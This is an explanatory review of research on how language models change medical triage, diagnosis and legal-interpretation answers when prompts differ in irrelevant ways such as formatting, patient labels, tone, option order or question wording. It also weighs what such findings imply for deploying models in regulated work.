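# Sensitivity of language models to irrelevant prompt features as evidence about deployment in medicine, law and finance

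## Which features of a prompt are irrelevant, and why does that matter in regulated work?

Prompt sensitivity is a language model's tendency to give a different answer when the prompt, the text it is given, changes in a way that ought not to matter, such as its layout, the name of the person it describes or the order in which it lists the possible answers. This is mostly a nuisance in casual use, but in medicine, law and finance, professional standards and statutes limit the grounds on which anyone may decide. Prompt sensitivity could therefore be a reason not to use a model at all in these fields, though that is disputed.

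Suppose a patient writes to a clinic: "I have had pain in the lower right side of my belly since last night. It gets worse when I walk. I have vomited twice. Should I come in?" The same patient could have described the same symptoms like this: "hi, so sorry to bother you!! ive had pain in the lower right side of my belly since last nite, it gets worse when i walk. ive vomited twice.. should i come in??" A model that sorts the clinic's messages by urgency, a task known as triage, might answer the first message with "come in today" and the second with "rest at home and write again if it does not settle". The apology and the spelling would then have changed the advice, which should depend only on the symptoms.

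Real pairs can differ by even less. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models released in 2024 and 2025 a cancer patient's message about a week of difficult and painful swallowing. The reworded version mentioned "some" difficulty and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect of treatment. The physicians' majority view was that the patient needed a visit and a test or referral in either case. Four of the models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B and Qwen2.5-32B) recommended neither for the reworded message. Clinicians call this under-triage, meaning advice less urgent than the case needs. The researchers chose the pair as an illustration, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

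The way language models are trained may partly explain their sensitivity to irrelevant features. For most of its training, a model learns to predict the next word of text from the Internet, a task that does not separate the facts of a case from how they are told. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that this training affects performance even on tasks with a single correct answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was a probable sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. The wording of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 had to put sentences into cipher, it correctly encoded 21% of the probable ones and 11% of the improbable ones. The study set aside the later phase of training, which tunes a model to human preferences, and did not test medical or legal questions. It gives a reason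 to expect sensitivity to wording, but does not show what causes a model to change its answer in a particular clinical case.

The finding that irrelevant prompt features can change a model's answers is older than the worry about regulated work. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four worked examples before asking it to label short reviews as positive or negative. Reordering one set of four could move its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only separators, spacing, capitals and item numbering, and found gaps of up to 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B, though the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*,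 Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on multiple-choice questions and found a widespread bias towards particular letters, regardless of the options' content. Moving every right answer to D cut gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 67.2% to 60.9%. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) included a professional law test, on which GPT-4 scored 66.1% with the options in their usual order, 12.7 points less in the worst order and 12.1 more in the best. They used the answer key to pick those orders, so the gap of about 25 points is an upper limit that an ordinary user would not meet. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are best treated as historical.

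### Measuring a change in the answer

The early studies mostly reported accuracy over a whole test, which can hold steady while some answers become correct and others become wrong. But a patient or a defendant is affected by the individual answer. To measure changes in individual answers, researchers use matched pairs, each made up of two versions of one case that differ only in the feature under test. The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the model's decision changes.

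A flip rate means little without the repeat noise, which is the share of cases in which the same prompt, sent twice, gets two different decisions. This happens because most models choose their words partly at random. If 12 matched pairs in 100 flip, and 5 in 100 would have flipped with no edit, only the remaining 7 points, the excess flip rate, are evidence that the edit had an effect. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a collection of edited clinical cases, and the 2026 triage benchmark both use three runs of every prompt, which gives some protection against mistaking repeat noise for an effect.

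A low flip rate is also not always good, because a program that sent every caller to hospital would never change its answer. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests legal models with two kinds of edit. A should-not-change edit leaves the correct answer the same, so the model's answer should stay the same. A should-change edit alters a material fact, for instance by turning an intentional act into a negligent one, so the model's answer should change.

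### Relevance depends on the field

A feature of a prompt is irrelevant if, by the standards of the profession or the law, it should not affect the answer. The wording alone doesn't show which features are irrelevant. For example, the word "female" matters in a message about pelvic pain but not in one about a splinter.

Researchers who swap a patient's sex have to remove the cases in which it matters, and they remove a good many. For their earlier study, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, kept 61 of 100 cancer cases, 147 of 175 health questions from the website Reddit, and 1,333 of 2,000 examination-style cases. The 2026 benchmark did the sorting with a list of words such as "ovary", "prostate" and "pregnant". A word list is a blunt tool. This one also contains "thyroid" and "ultrasound", so it throws out cases in which sex is beside the point. It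 can also let through cases in which sex has some bearing. One sample case in *Sense and Sensitivity* describes a 19-year-old woman with a haemoglobin of 11 grams per decilitre, and none of the listed words appears in it, yet doctors judge haemoglobin against different normal ranges in men and women. (The diagnosis in that case turns on another test, so the harm to the experiment is probably slight.)

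Different features are irrelevant in law. Chen and colleagues list the defendant's wealth, gender, ethnicity and education as features that should not affect the verdict in a criminal case, while the sum involved, the severity of the harm and a claim of self-defence may. They also treat unrelated earlier behaviour as irrelevant but recidivism as material. A case file can include both the defendant's savings and the value of the stolen goods, but only the value of the goods bears on guilt. Relevance depends on the question as well as the field. Wealth has no bearing on whether someone committed theft, but it properly affects the penalty in countries that scale fines to income.

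In lending, a feature can be irrelevant because the law excludes it. Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts or forbids decisions. Lenders are not allowed to consider it, even if it helped to predict repayment in some set of past loans. A patient's typing errors are irrelevant for a different reason, which is that they give no information about the illness. A more accurate model would therefore be expected to ignore typing errors, but it would not necessarily ignore race.

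### Four groups of features

The features that researchers vary fall into four groups.

| Group | What varies | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | formatting, typing errors, order of options | extra spaces; the whole message in capitals |
| Person | names, gender, dialect | "66-year-old male" becomes "66-year-old female" |
| Framing | tone, a relative's opinion, a suggested answer | "my arms hurt" becomes "my arms really hurt" |
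| Extra facts | true details with no bearing on the case | the patient's marital status; publicity around a trial |

The categories of irrelevant features overlap. In 2025, Gourabathina and colleagues chose nine edits of presentation, gender and tone to imitate particular kinds of patient. Typing errors and stray spaces represented people with limited English or little ease with technology, and hesitant wording represented people with health anxiety. The researchers also noted that earlier research associates hesitant and colourful language with female writers. A model that changes its advice after an edit of tone may therefore be reacting to the tone itself or to the sex it suggests.

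Framing includes pressure from other people's views. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell when the prompt stated an outside opinion assertively. It advises users to hedge such statements, but in the swallowing case a little hedging was enough to lose the patient an appointment. *Robust or Suggestible?* examines whether extra facts, such as education and marital status, affect predictions of drug side effects by ChatGPT-4o and a smaller medical model.

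Confidence that an edit is harmless depends partly on how it was made. A simple text rule can add spaces or capitals without changing any symptoms. Edits of tone usually come from another language model following an instruction. For hesitant wording, *The MedPerturb Dataset* asks for language that makes the patient "sound more unsure". Such a rewrite can change the content. In one pair from the 2026 benchmark, a patient who seemed to have both diarrhoea and constipation "might" have both after the edit. All five models then recommended a test or referral that they had not recommended before, while most of the physicians saw no need for one in either version. Arguably, though, doubt about the symptoms is itself a reason to investigate.

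### When anxiety is information

Worry is the most contested feature, because some health services deliberately collect it. Thilsted, Folke and colleagues (2021), in *Possible associations between callers' degree-of-worry and their socioeconomic status*, describe a tool for out-of-hours telephone lines that asks callers to rate their own worry as a measure of urgency. Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) report the association in their title, *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage*. The evidence for children is mixed. *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline* analysed 2,857 calls and found that high parental worry was associated with higher odds of a hospital stay of a day or more (odds ratio 3.33, 95% CI 1.53 to 7.21). *Impact of parental and healthcare professional concern* found that parents' concern was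 associated with bacterial infection, but found no clear association with sepsis within 48 hours after adjustment for other factors. *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children* still treats the diagnostic value of parental worry as an open question.

A model is not necessarily right to change its advice when a message sounds anxious, because a few hedging words inserted by a program differ from a caller's rating on a scale. The sample rewrite given to GPT-4o in the 2026 study turns "Should I be worried?!" into "I'm not sure if I should be worried?", which if anything sounds calmer. The study addresses this problem by testing whether models change their recommendations when physicians do not, and it repeats the analysis on only the cases in which the physicians' majority view did not change. It acknowledges that an unchanged yes or no from physicians does not prove two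 texts clinically equivalent. A change in recommendation caused by extra spaces is therefore much better evidence of a fault than one caused by an anxious tone.

In the helpline study, an irrelevant feature of the person also got in the way of a possibly relevant one. Parents with a foreign accent often rated their worry as high, and call-handlers often ignored or interrupted them.

### From a changed answer to a decision against deployment

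Flips matter in regulated fields for reasons beyond accuracy. Chen and colleagues write that the rule of law values treating similar cases similarly and tracing legal conclusions back to explicit rules. If the edit really is irrelevant, a flip on a matched pair violates the first of these values, and one can see this without knowing which answer was correct. Flips also make a model's stated reasons less trustworthy. A model can fluently justify either sending a patient home or calling the patient in, but if tidier spelling would have reversed the advice, the justification doesn't fully explain it. Flips may also affect some groups of patients more than others, since poor spelling and uncertain English are far more common in some groups.

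What follows for deployment is less obvious. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author of both triage studies, said of the 2025 one that it "is strong evidence that models must be audited before use in health care", according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. The 2026 paper goes further and opposes clinical use without oversight by clinicians. Neither statement amounts to saying that a sensitive model should stay out of use. To get from "the answer moves with an irrelevant feature" to "the system should not be deployed", one needs at least these premises:

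1. The feature is irrelevant by the standards of the field (the relevance premise).
2. The answer moved because of that feature, and not because of repeat noise or the design of the test (the attribution premise).
3. A model that flips in tests will also fail with real patients, clients and applicants (the transfer premise).
4. Those failures do enough harm, or break a firm enough rule, to outweigh the good the system does (the seriousness premise).
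5. The comparator would do better (the comparator premise). The comparator is whatever would make the decision if the model were not used: a doctor, a loan officer, older software or nobody.
6. No practical remedy reduces the sensitivity far enough (the remedy premise).

The direction of the flips matters a good deal to the fourth premise. Abinitha Gourabathina, the lead author of both triage studies, told MIT News that failing to recommend a visit the patient needs is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one. Two models with the same flip rate could therefore deserve different verdicts if one errs toward unnecessary visits and the other toward missed ones.

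The argument can be shorter for protected attributes. If a lender's model lowers applicants' chances because of their race, the lender cannot defend the model by showing that it saves money or that the loan officers it replaced were worse. The weighing in the fourth premise and the comparison in the fifth are therefore largely unnecessary. Both are still needed for typing errors and tone, and much of the disagreement about deployment is over these two steps. If one of the premises fails, a weaker conclusion may still hold, such as that the model should be audited before use or that a clinician should review every message for which it recommends that the patient stay at home.

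## What changes a model's medical advice when the illness stays the same?

Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) tested how the style of a patient's message affects the advice a model gives. They took 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit, made nine altered copies of each, and asked four models what the patient should do. The models were GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med-20B, which was built for medical use. Newer models have since replaced all four.

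Simple text rules made five of the edits. Each rule either changed every full stop to an exclamation mark, put the whole text in capitals, put it all in lower case, added typing errors at 3% of positions, or added stray spaces and line breaks at 1.5%. Llama-3-8B made the other four by following short instructions to swap the patient's gender, remove it, make the patient sound unsure, or add colourful language such as "wow" and "really".

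Each model answered every version three times in free text. Llama-3-8B then extracted three decisions from the answers: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic, or receive a test or other resource. The researchers reran the original messages to measure repeat noise and subtracted it from the flip rates. The table gives the resulting excess flip rates for the home-care decision, in percentage points.

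| Edit | Decision changed | Changed to home care | Wrongly changed to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
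| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

A change to home care counts as wrong if clinicians' answers show that the patient needed more care. Clinicians' answers were available for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. On average, about 4 in every 100 of these cases ended in under-triage that rerunning the original message would not have produced. Decisions about clinic visits and tests were steadier, changing by about 3 points each.

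Press coverage made the result sound more one-sided than it was. MIT News reported that all nine edits raised self-care suggestions by 7 to 9 percent, but the figure of about 7 points counts changes in either direction. Changes towards self-care averaged 4.6 points, and for typing errors they were too few to distinguish from the variation between repeated runs. Even the 4.6 points are not a net shift, because they do not subtract the patients whose advice changed the other way.

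### Women and men

After most of the edits, the models dropped the advice to visit a clinic more often for women than for men, and they were also wrong to drop it more often for women. When the prompt contained stray spaces, they made about 7% more errors for women. Answers about home care changed more often for men, but women were still more likely to be wrongly told to stay at home.

These comparisons are between women and men who had different illnesses, so some of the gap could come from the mix of cases. Swapping the gender within a case avoids this problem. Doing so changed the home-care decision by 7.8 points, but that figure pools swaps in both directions, so it does not show which sex lost care.

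The researchers also removed all gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's sex. The most accurate model was right only 55% of the time, yet the care it recommended still differed between patients it guessed were women and those it guessed were men. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the cancer patients it guessed were women. The researchers plan to examine whether models associate milder cases with women, which might explain the difference.

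A separate experiment asked for a diagnosis in 1,333 examination-style cases. It tested seven of the edits, leaving out the two that changed tone. These lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5% when the model read the case as a written summary and by 7.6% when it gathered the facts over several turns of conversation. At least for diagnosis, this does not support MIT News's statement that conversation makes the problem worse.

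The study has some weaknesses. Llama-3-8B wrote four of the edits, scored the answers to the cancer and Reddit cases, and was also one of the models tested, though the researchers checked its scoring by hand. They also ran the models with randomness switched off, which should have removed most of the variation between repeated runs. But the paper gives the baseline rate of change in that run as 0% in one place and 24% in another, so little can be concluded from it.

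### Edits that leave the clinical content alone

The 5 to 6 points from capital letters and stray spaces are harder to attribute to a change in meaning than the 13 points from colourful language. One colourful rewrite changed a patient's question from whether a rash was a side effect to whether it was "really" a side effect, which arguably adds a doubt the patient had not expressed.

A later study, *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), found models less sensitive to spelling errors. It tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older kind of text classifier, on judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease and answering questions about patient notes. The edits were typing errors, homophones (such as "heel" for "heal") and deleted words, and they were far heavier than those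 in the triage study. In 151 of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%, and in 15 it fell by more than half. Deletions did the most harm, as expected, since they remove information.

The two studies are compatible because Joshi and colleagues measured performance over a whole test, not changes in individual answers. One of their examples shows how an edit can raise accuracy for a bad reason. An abstract about gallbladder cancer was officially labelled "digestive system disease". The model classed it as a tumour, which was marked wrong, and gave the official answer only after the edit had garbled words such as "cancer". None of the three tasks involved deciding what a patient should do, so the study offers little reassurance about triage.

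The order and labels of answer options also have no clinical content. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 models on 8,742 cases from 15 medical datasets. They included general models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8, medical models, and decision models such as Jev, which score a list of possible answers instead of writing text. All had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

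The paper illustrates its three edits with a patient whose scan shows an inflamed appendix. The original prompt offers A for appendicitis, B for cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), C for pancreatitis and D for diverticulitis.

- **Relabelling** replaces the letters with the numbers 1 to 4, so that the right answer is now 1.
- **Reordering** keeps the letters but moves the diagnoses, so that appendicitis is now C.
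- **Option-by-option scoring** asks a separate yes-or-no question about each diagnosis. The probability of "yes" for each one is then divided by the sum for all four. If appendicitis gets 0.84 and the others 0.02 each, its score is 0.84 / 0.90, or about 0.93, and it wins.

A decision counts as reversed if the model picks a different diagnosis after the options are reordered. The table shows the share of reversed decisions for five of the models and how reordering affected accuracy.

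| Model | Relabelling | Reordering | Option-by-option scoring | Accuracy change after reordering (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3-27B (decision model) | 2.5% | 4.5% | 7.3% | +0.3 |
| Jev-1.14 (decision model) | 3.4% | 6.5% | 7.1% | 0.0 |
| Gemma4-31B-IT (general) | 3.5% | 6.3% | 12.4% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (general) | 5.1% | 10.3% | 16.9% | −0.2 |
| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical) | 6.4% | 16.6% | 33.9% | +1.4 |

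Reordering reversed one in six of Baichuan's decisions while slightly raising its accuracy. Random variation between runs probably explains little of this, because the researchers took the answer with the highest probability instead of sampling words at random. Option-by-option scoring had a larger effect, which is less surprising because judging one diagnosis on its own is a somewhat different task from choosing the best of four.

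The position and letter biases that researchers measured in 2023 therefore persist in some form in 2026 models. However, none of the 23 models is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and the test did not allow models to reason before answering, as many chat models now do. The published rates also combine triage with diagnosis, drug safety and the reading of vital signs, so they do not show how often a reversal would have sent an urgent patient home.

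### Brand and generic drug names

Swapping a drug's generic name for its brand name also leaves the content unchanged, since both refer to the same medicine. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) made such swaps in two sets of medical exam questions, using physician-annotated name pairs. Accuracy fell by 1 to 10% across the open and commercial models they tested.

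They suggest that the models may have seen the test questions during training. Changing a drug's name would then disrupt the models' memory of a question more than any medical reasoning, and the original scores would have been too high. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, points to another possible cause. Many generic names have an ending that indicates the type of drug, such as "-pril" or "-olol". Ai2 found that its model Olmo 3 appeared to rely on such clues for 12 to 18% of the drugs tested, and showed little drug-specific knowledge of a further 51 to 59%. Brand names usually lack these endings, so replacing a generic name with a brand name would remove the clue.

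This matters most for patients, who often write "Tylenol" or "Advil" where a doctor would use the generic name. Chatbots also adapt their vocabulary to the person asking. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, answers that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline used its brand name, Zoloft, 35% of the time when a patient was asking and 17% when a clinician was. This changes the wording but not the treatment, and it probably helps the patient. The dangerous error would be to miss an interaction or an allergy because the patient used the less familiar name. A fall in exam accuracy does not show how often that happens.

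### Labels that describe the patient

The largest experiment on patients' backgrounds appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement by their own institution, Mount Sinai.

An earlier and smaller version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about the method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 emergency cases. Each case had one version with no label and 23 that each added a label, such as "Black", "unhoused", "high-income" or "bisexual". Nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Gemma 2, then had to choose from fixed answers to four questions: how urgent the case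 was, which tests it needed, where to treat the patient and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

The labels had little effect on most of these decisions. The average gap between labelled and unlabelled cases was 0.7 to 2.3% for urgency, 0.3 to 1.2% for tests and 1.0 to 2.4% for treatment. For mental health assessment it ranged from 2.2% for Gemma-2-9B to 25.0% for Qwen-2-72B, with GPT-4o at 22.2%. The researchers did not send identical prompts more than once, so it is unknown how much the answers vary by chance. Chance variation could account for some of the gaps of 1 or 2%, but hardly for gaps above 20%.

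One case was a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was labelled heterosexual, bisexual, gay or lesbian, transgender or non-binary, but not when there was no label. This suggests that part of the effect comes from mentioning sexuality at all, perhaps because models treat any detail in a case description as relevant. The particular label also matters, since across all the cases the models recommended assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones.

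The published study found the same pattern. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labeled high-income, while often recommending only basic tests or none for those labeled low- or middle-income.

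Some labels are more relevant to care than others. Race has no bearing on whether back pain needs a psychiatric assessment, but a doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover. The higher admission rates for unhoused patients in the 2024 version are therefore weaker evidence of a fault. Higher rates of depression among homeless and LGBTQIA+ people might also justify some psychiatric assessments, but two physicians who reviewed the cases where the recommendation changed saw no reason for one in any of them.

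The kind of error that causes harm also differs between these decisions. With scans, the main danger is that a poorer patient goes without one. With mental health, recommending more care can do harm, because an unnecessary referral can stigmatise patients and lead a doctor to blame a physical symptom on the mind.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a July 2025 study of the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, found that sex, ethnicity, income and insurance status affected the models' answers, and that education did less often. Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication than men.

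### Edits that may change the question

Some well-known results come from edits that leave the patient unchanged but make the task harder. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 medical examination questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In March and April 2025, the researchers gave six models both versions of those 68 questions and asked them to reason step by step.

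All six models did worse on the new version. The two built for reasoning lost the least: DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25, and Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 55 to 29.

Bedi and colleagues take these losses as a sign that the models rely on familiar patterns of answers. A milder reading is that a test-taker can often recognise a good option without being sure that every other option is wrong. The study did not test doctors on the altered questions, so it cannot show how much of the loss is peculiar to models. The weakness seems to persist in models newer than those of 2025. Du and colleagues made a similar replacement in 2,382 questions and found that most of the models they tested had trouble recognising that the correct answer was missing. In practice, the dangerous error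 would be to choose a treatment from a list when none suits the patient.

It is also unclear whether deleting information from a case counts as an irrelevant change. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* found that GPT-4o was stable when parts of a case were missing, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more affected by the removal of the patient's medical history. It is not obvious which model did better, because if the history was relevant, the answer perhaps should have changed.

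The edits so far changed the case or its answer options, but clinicians also word their requests in different ways. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested three models that a hospital could run on its own computers (DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B). The models were given six invented emergencies, such as pneumonia progressing to sepsis, each of which unfolded in three stages. At every stage, they assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions in response to a neutral request or one of 20 variations on it.

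At the last stage, a model's top-ranked action differed from its choice under the neutral request in 25 to 58% of comparisons. For all three models, the probabilities of actions also shifted more than those of diagnoses. So a model's diagnosis might change little while its recommendation switches between antibiotics and intensive care.

These rates probably overestimate sensitivity to irrelevant features. They are raw flip rates, so they include any changes that would occur if the same prompt were repeated. Each model also kept its earlier answers in the conversation, so a small difference at the first stage could grow later. Gemma's top choice changed in 4% of comparisons at the first stage and 39% at the last. Some of the variations were also relevant to the decision. A request to avoid missing severe illness, which was among the most disruptive variations for DeepSeek-R1, is a fair reason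 to choose a more cautious action. A polite phrase gives no reason to change the advice, yet it disrupted gpt-oss more than any other variation in one of the three test conditions.

Harada did not measure whether any of the actions were correct. In these emergencies, no direction of error is generally safe. Intravenous fluids can save a patient with sepsis but harm one whose lungs are filling with fluid because of heart failure, and the six cases included both conditions.

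### Which effects recur

The best-supported finding is that formatting changes some individual decisions even when overall accuracy stays nearly the same. Gourabathina and colleagues found this in older models' free-text answers to patient messages, and Du and colleagues found it in the forced choices of models from 2026. Two independent studies also found that models have trouble when the correct answer is missing. Both versions of the Mount Sinai work found a link between income and scans, but they share a team and a method. The Chinese study, in which income also affected the answers, is therefore more independent support.

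The evidence about women is more limited. Two studies found that models recommended less care for women, but one measured clinic visits and the other pain medication, and the clinic-visit study compared women and men with different illnesses. Only Harada reports that models' recommended actions are less stable than their diagnoses.

The direction of the change differs between studies. Most style edits shifted the advice for some patients towards home care, whereas labels such as "Black" or "unhoused" shifted it towards more urgent and invasive care. Gourabathina and colleagues warn that they set out to show that answers change, not that any given change will reliably occur. Making a model more cautious overall would therefore not be enough, because it might reduce missed appointments but add to the unnecessary psychiatric referrals.

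## What changes a model's legal conclusions when the facts and law stay the same?

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". In the first case, a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline wanted his landscaping insurance to cover a claim over a child's injury. The second case was about whether threatening someone with a gun counts as physically restraining them. Newsom described the answers in concurring opinions, which accompany a court's decision but do not bind later courts.

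US courts often read statutes and contracts by their ordinary meaning, as an ordinary English speaker would understand the words. Judges usually rely on intuition and dictionaries, and sometimes on surveys or large collections of text. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested in a Supreme Court hearing that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful method. A model is much cheaper than a poll. Newsom reasoned that models can predict how people ordinarily use words because they learn from a wide range of writing, from novels to comment threads. In the second case he gave them a smaller role, as a supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools. But a model can only stand in for a poll if its answer does not depend on trivial details of the question.

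### Paraphrases of five contracts

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued in *Generative Interpretation* (2024) that models could help courts interpret contracts. Jonathan Choi tested models on their five contract scenarios in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each scenario and found that the relative probability of the two possible answers varied considerably across them. Results also depended on which model he used and how he converted its output into an answer.

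Ten thousand prompts about five disputes reveal more about those disputes than about contracts in general. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) also note that some paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so a few may have changed the question. An answer's probability can fall from 95% to 60% without reversing the verdict, so a wide spread of probabilities does not necessarily mean a high flip rate.

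### Nine ways to ask one question

Purushothama and colleagues varied only the question at the end of each scenario. The scenarios were 138 short disputes based on real insurance contracts, such as whether a satellite navigation system is a car "accessory". In an earlier study, 1,338 native English speakers in the United States had judged the same disputes, with about 30 answers to each. Purushothama's team tested GPT-4 and 14 open models, the largest of which were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. All 15 date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced them.

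The table shows the nine wordings for the trampoline scenario. For each model and scenario, one of the two verdicts was more common across the nine wordings. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of cases in which each wording produced the other verdict.

| Question | Answer that means "covered" | Less common verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | yes | 9% |
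| Is John covered, no or yes? | yes | 13% |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | no | 24% |
| Option A: covered. Option B: not covered. | A | 39% |
| Option A: not covered. Option B: covered. | B | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | no | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | no | 61% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | yes | 44% |

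Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. The counts imply that two of the nine wordings picked at random give different verdicts in about 47% of cases across all models and about 31% for GPT-4. Random variation between runs probably explains little of this, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling one answer at random.

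Much of the 47% comes from models whose answers barely depended on the scenario. Asked the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same verdict in all 138 scenarios, and three more did so in at least 127. A model that answers "yes" to everything will reverse its verdict when the question changes from whether the customer is covered to whether he is not. These reversals show that the model cannot do the task, which a simple accuracy test would also have shown. Llama-3.3-70B, a far more capable model, also had trouble with negation. The share of scenarios in which it found the customer covered changed by 46 percentage points when "do you agree that he is covered" became "do you agree that he is not covered".

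The models were steadier when the wording changed from "yes or no" to "no or yes", a variation a judge is more likely to use than asking whether a chatbot disagrees that John is not covered. Whenever those two wordings lead to different verdicts, one of them must have produced the less common verdict, so their flip rate cannot exceed 22%. That is still a lot for a change that no reader would notice. Even without the four most disruptive wordings, the remaining five led to a unanimous verdict in only a third of cases.

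The models' answers also matched people's answers only moderately. GPT-4 came closest with the plain yes-or-no question, where its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought the customer was covered (R² = 0.60). Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27. With one of the other wordings, Llama's answers were negatively correlated with people's. Even with the best cut-off, chosen using the human answers, GPT-4 predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

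One of GPT-4's errors concerned a sculptor who filled her bathtub with paint, which leaked through a crack and damaged her walls. Her insurance policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the damage, but only 17% of people agreed.

Newer models may be much less sensitive to wording. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found GPT-5 relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, though the follow-up used fewer wordings. GPT-5's answers still did not match people's well. If that result holds up, the bigger problem for a judge who uses a current model is that it can be wrong about what ordinary people think even when its answers stay the same across wordings.

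### Law compared with medicine

Legal answers might be more fragile than medical ones, since law depends on which text is authoritative and in force. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) made the same six format changes to multiple-choice questions in law and medicine. Their format results cover two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B.

Four of the changes don't alter the substance of the question. They replace the option letters with Roman numerals, remove the labels, always put the correct answer last, or ask for the three wrong answers instead of the right one. None of these changed a model's average accuracy by more than 6.3 points in law or 6.4 points in medicine, so on this evidence models are not clearly more sensitive to them in law.

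The large effects came from two edits that change the task. Replacing the correct option with a statement that none of the options is correct lowered Gemini's score by 35.5 points in law and 29.0 in medicine, and GPT-OSS's by 31.2 and 19.4. The losses were larger in law, but this edit, which Bedi and colleagues also made to medical questions, makes the task harder. Removing the question and leaving only the options lowered scores more in medicine (about 40 points) than in law (about 20). Gemini still answered 65% of the legal questions correctly without seeing them, which suggests that the answer can be inferred from the legal options. That is a flaw in the exam as much as in the model.

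Molfetta and colleagues base their conclusion that legal models are sensitive to superficial formatting on two changes that are not superficial. Their accuracy figures could also understate how many answers changed, because answers that became correct would offset answers that became incorrect.

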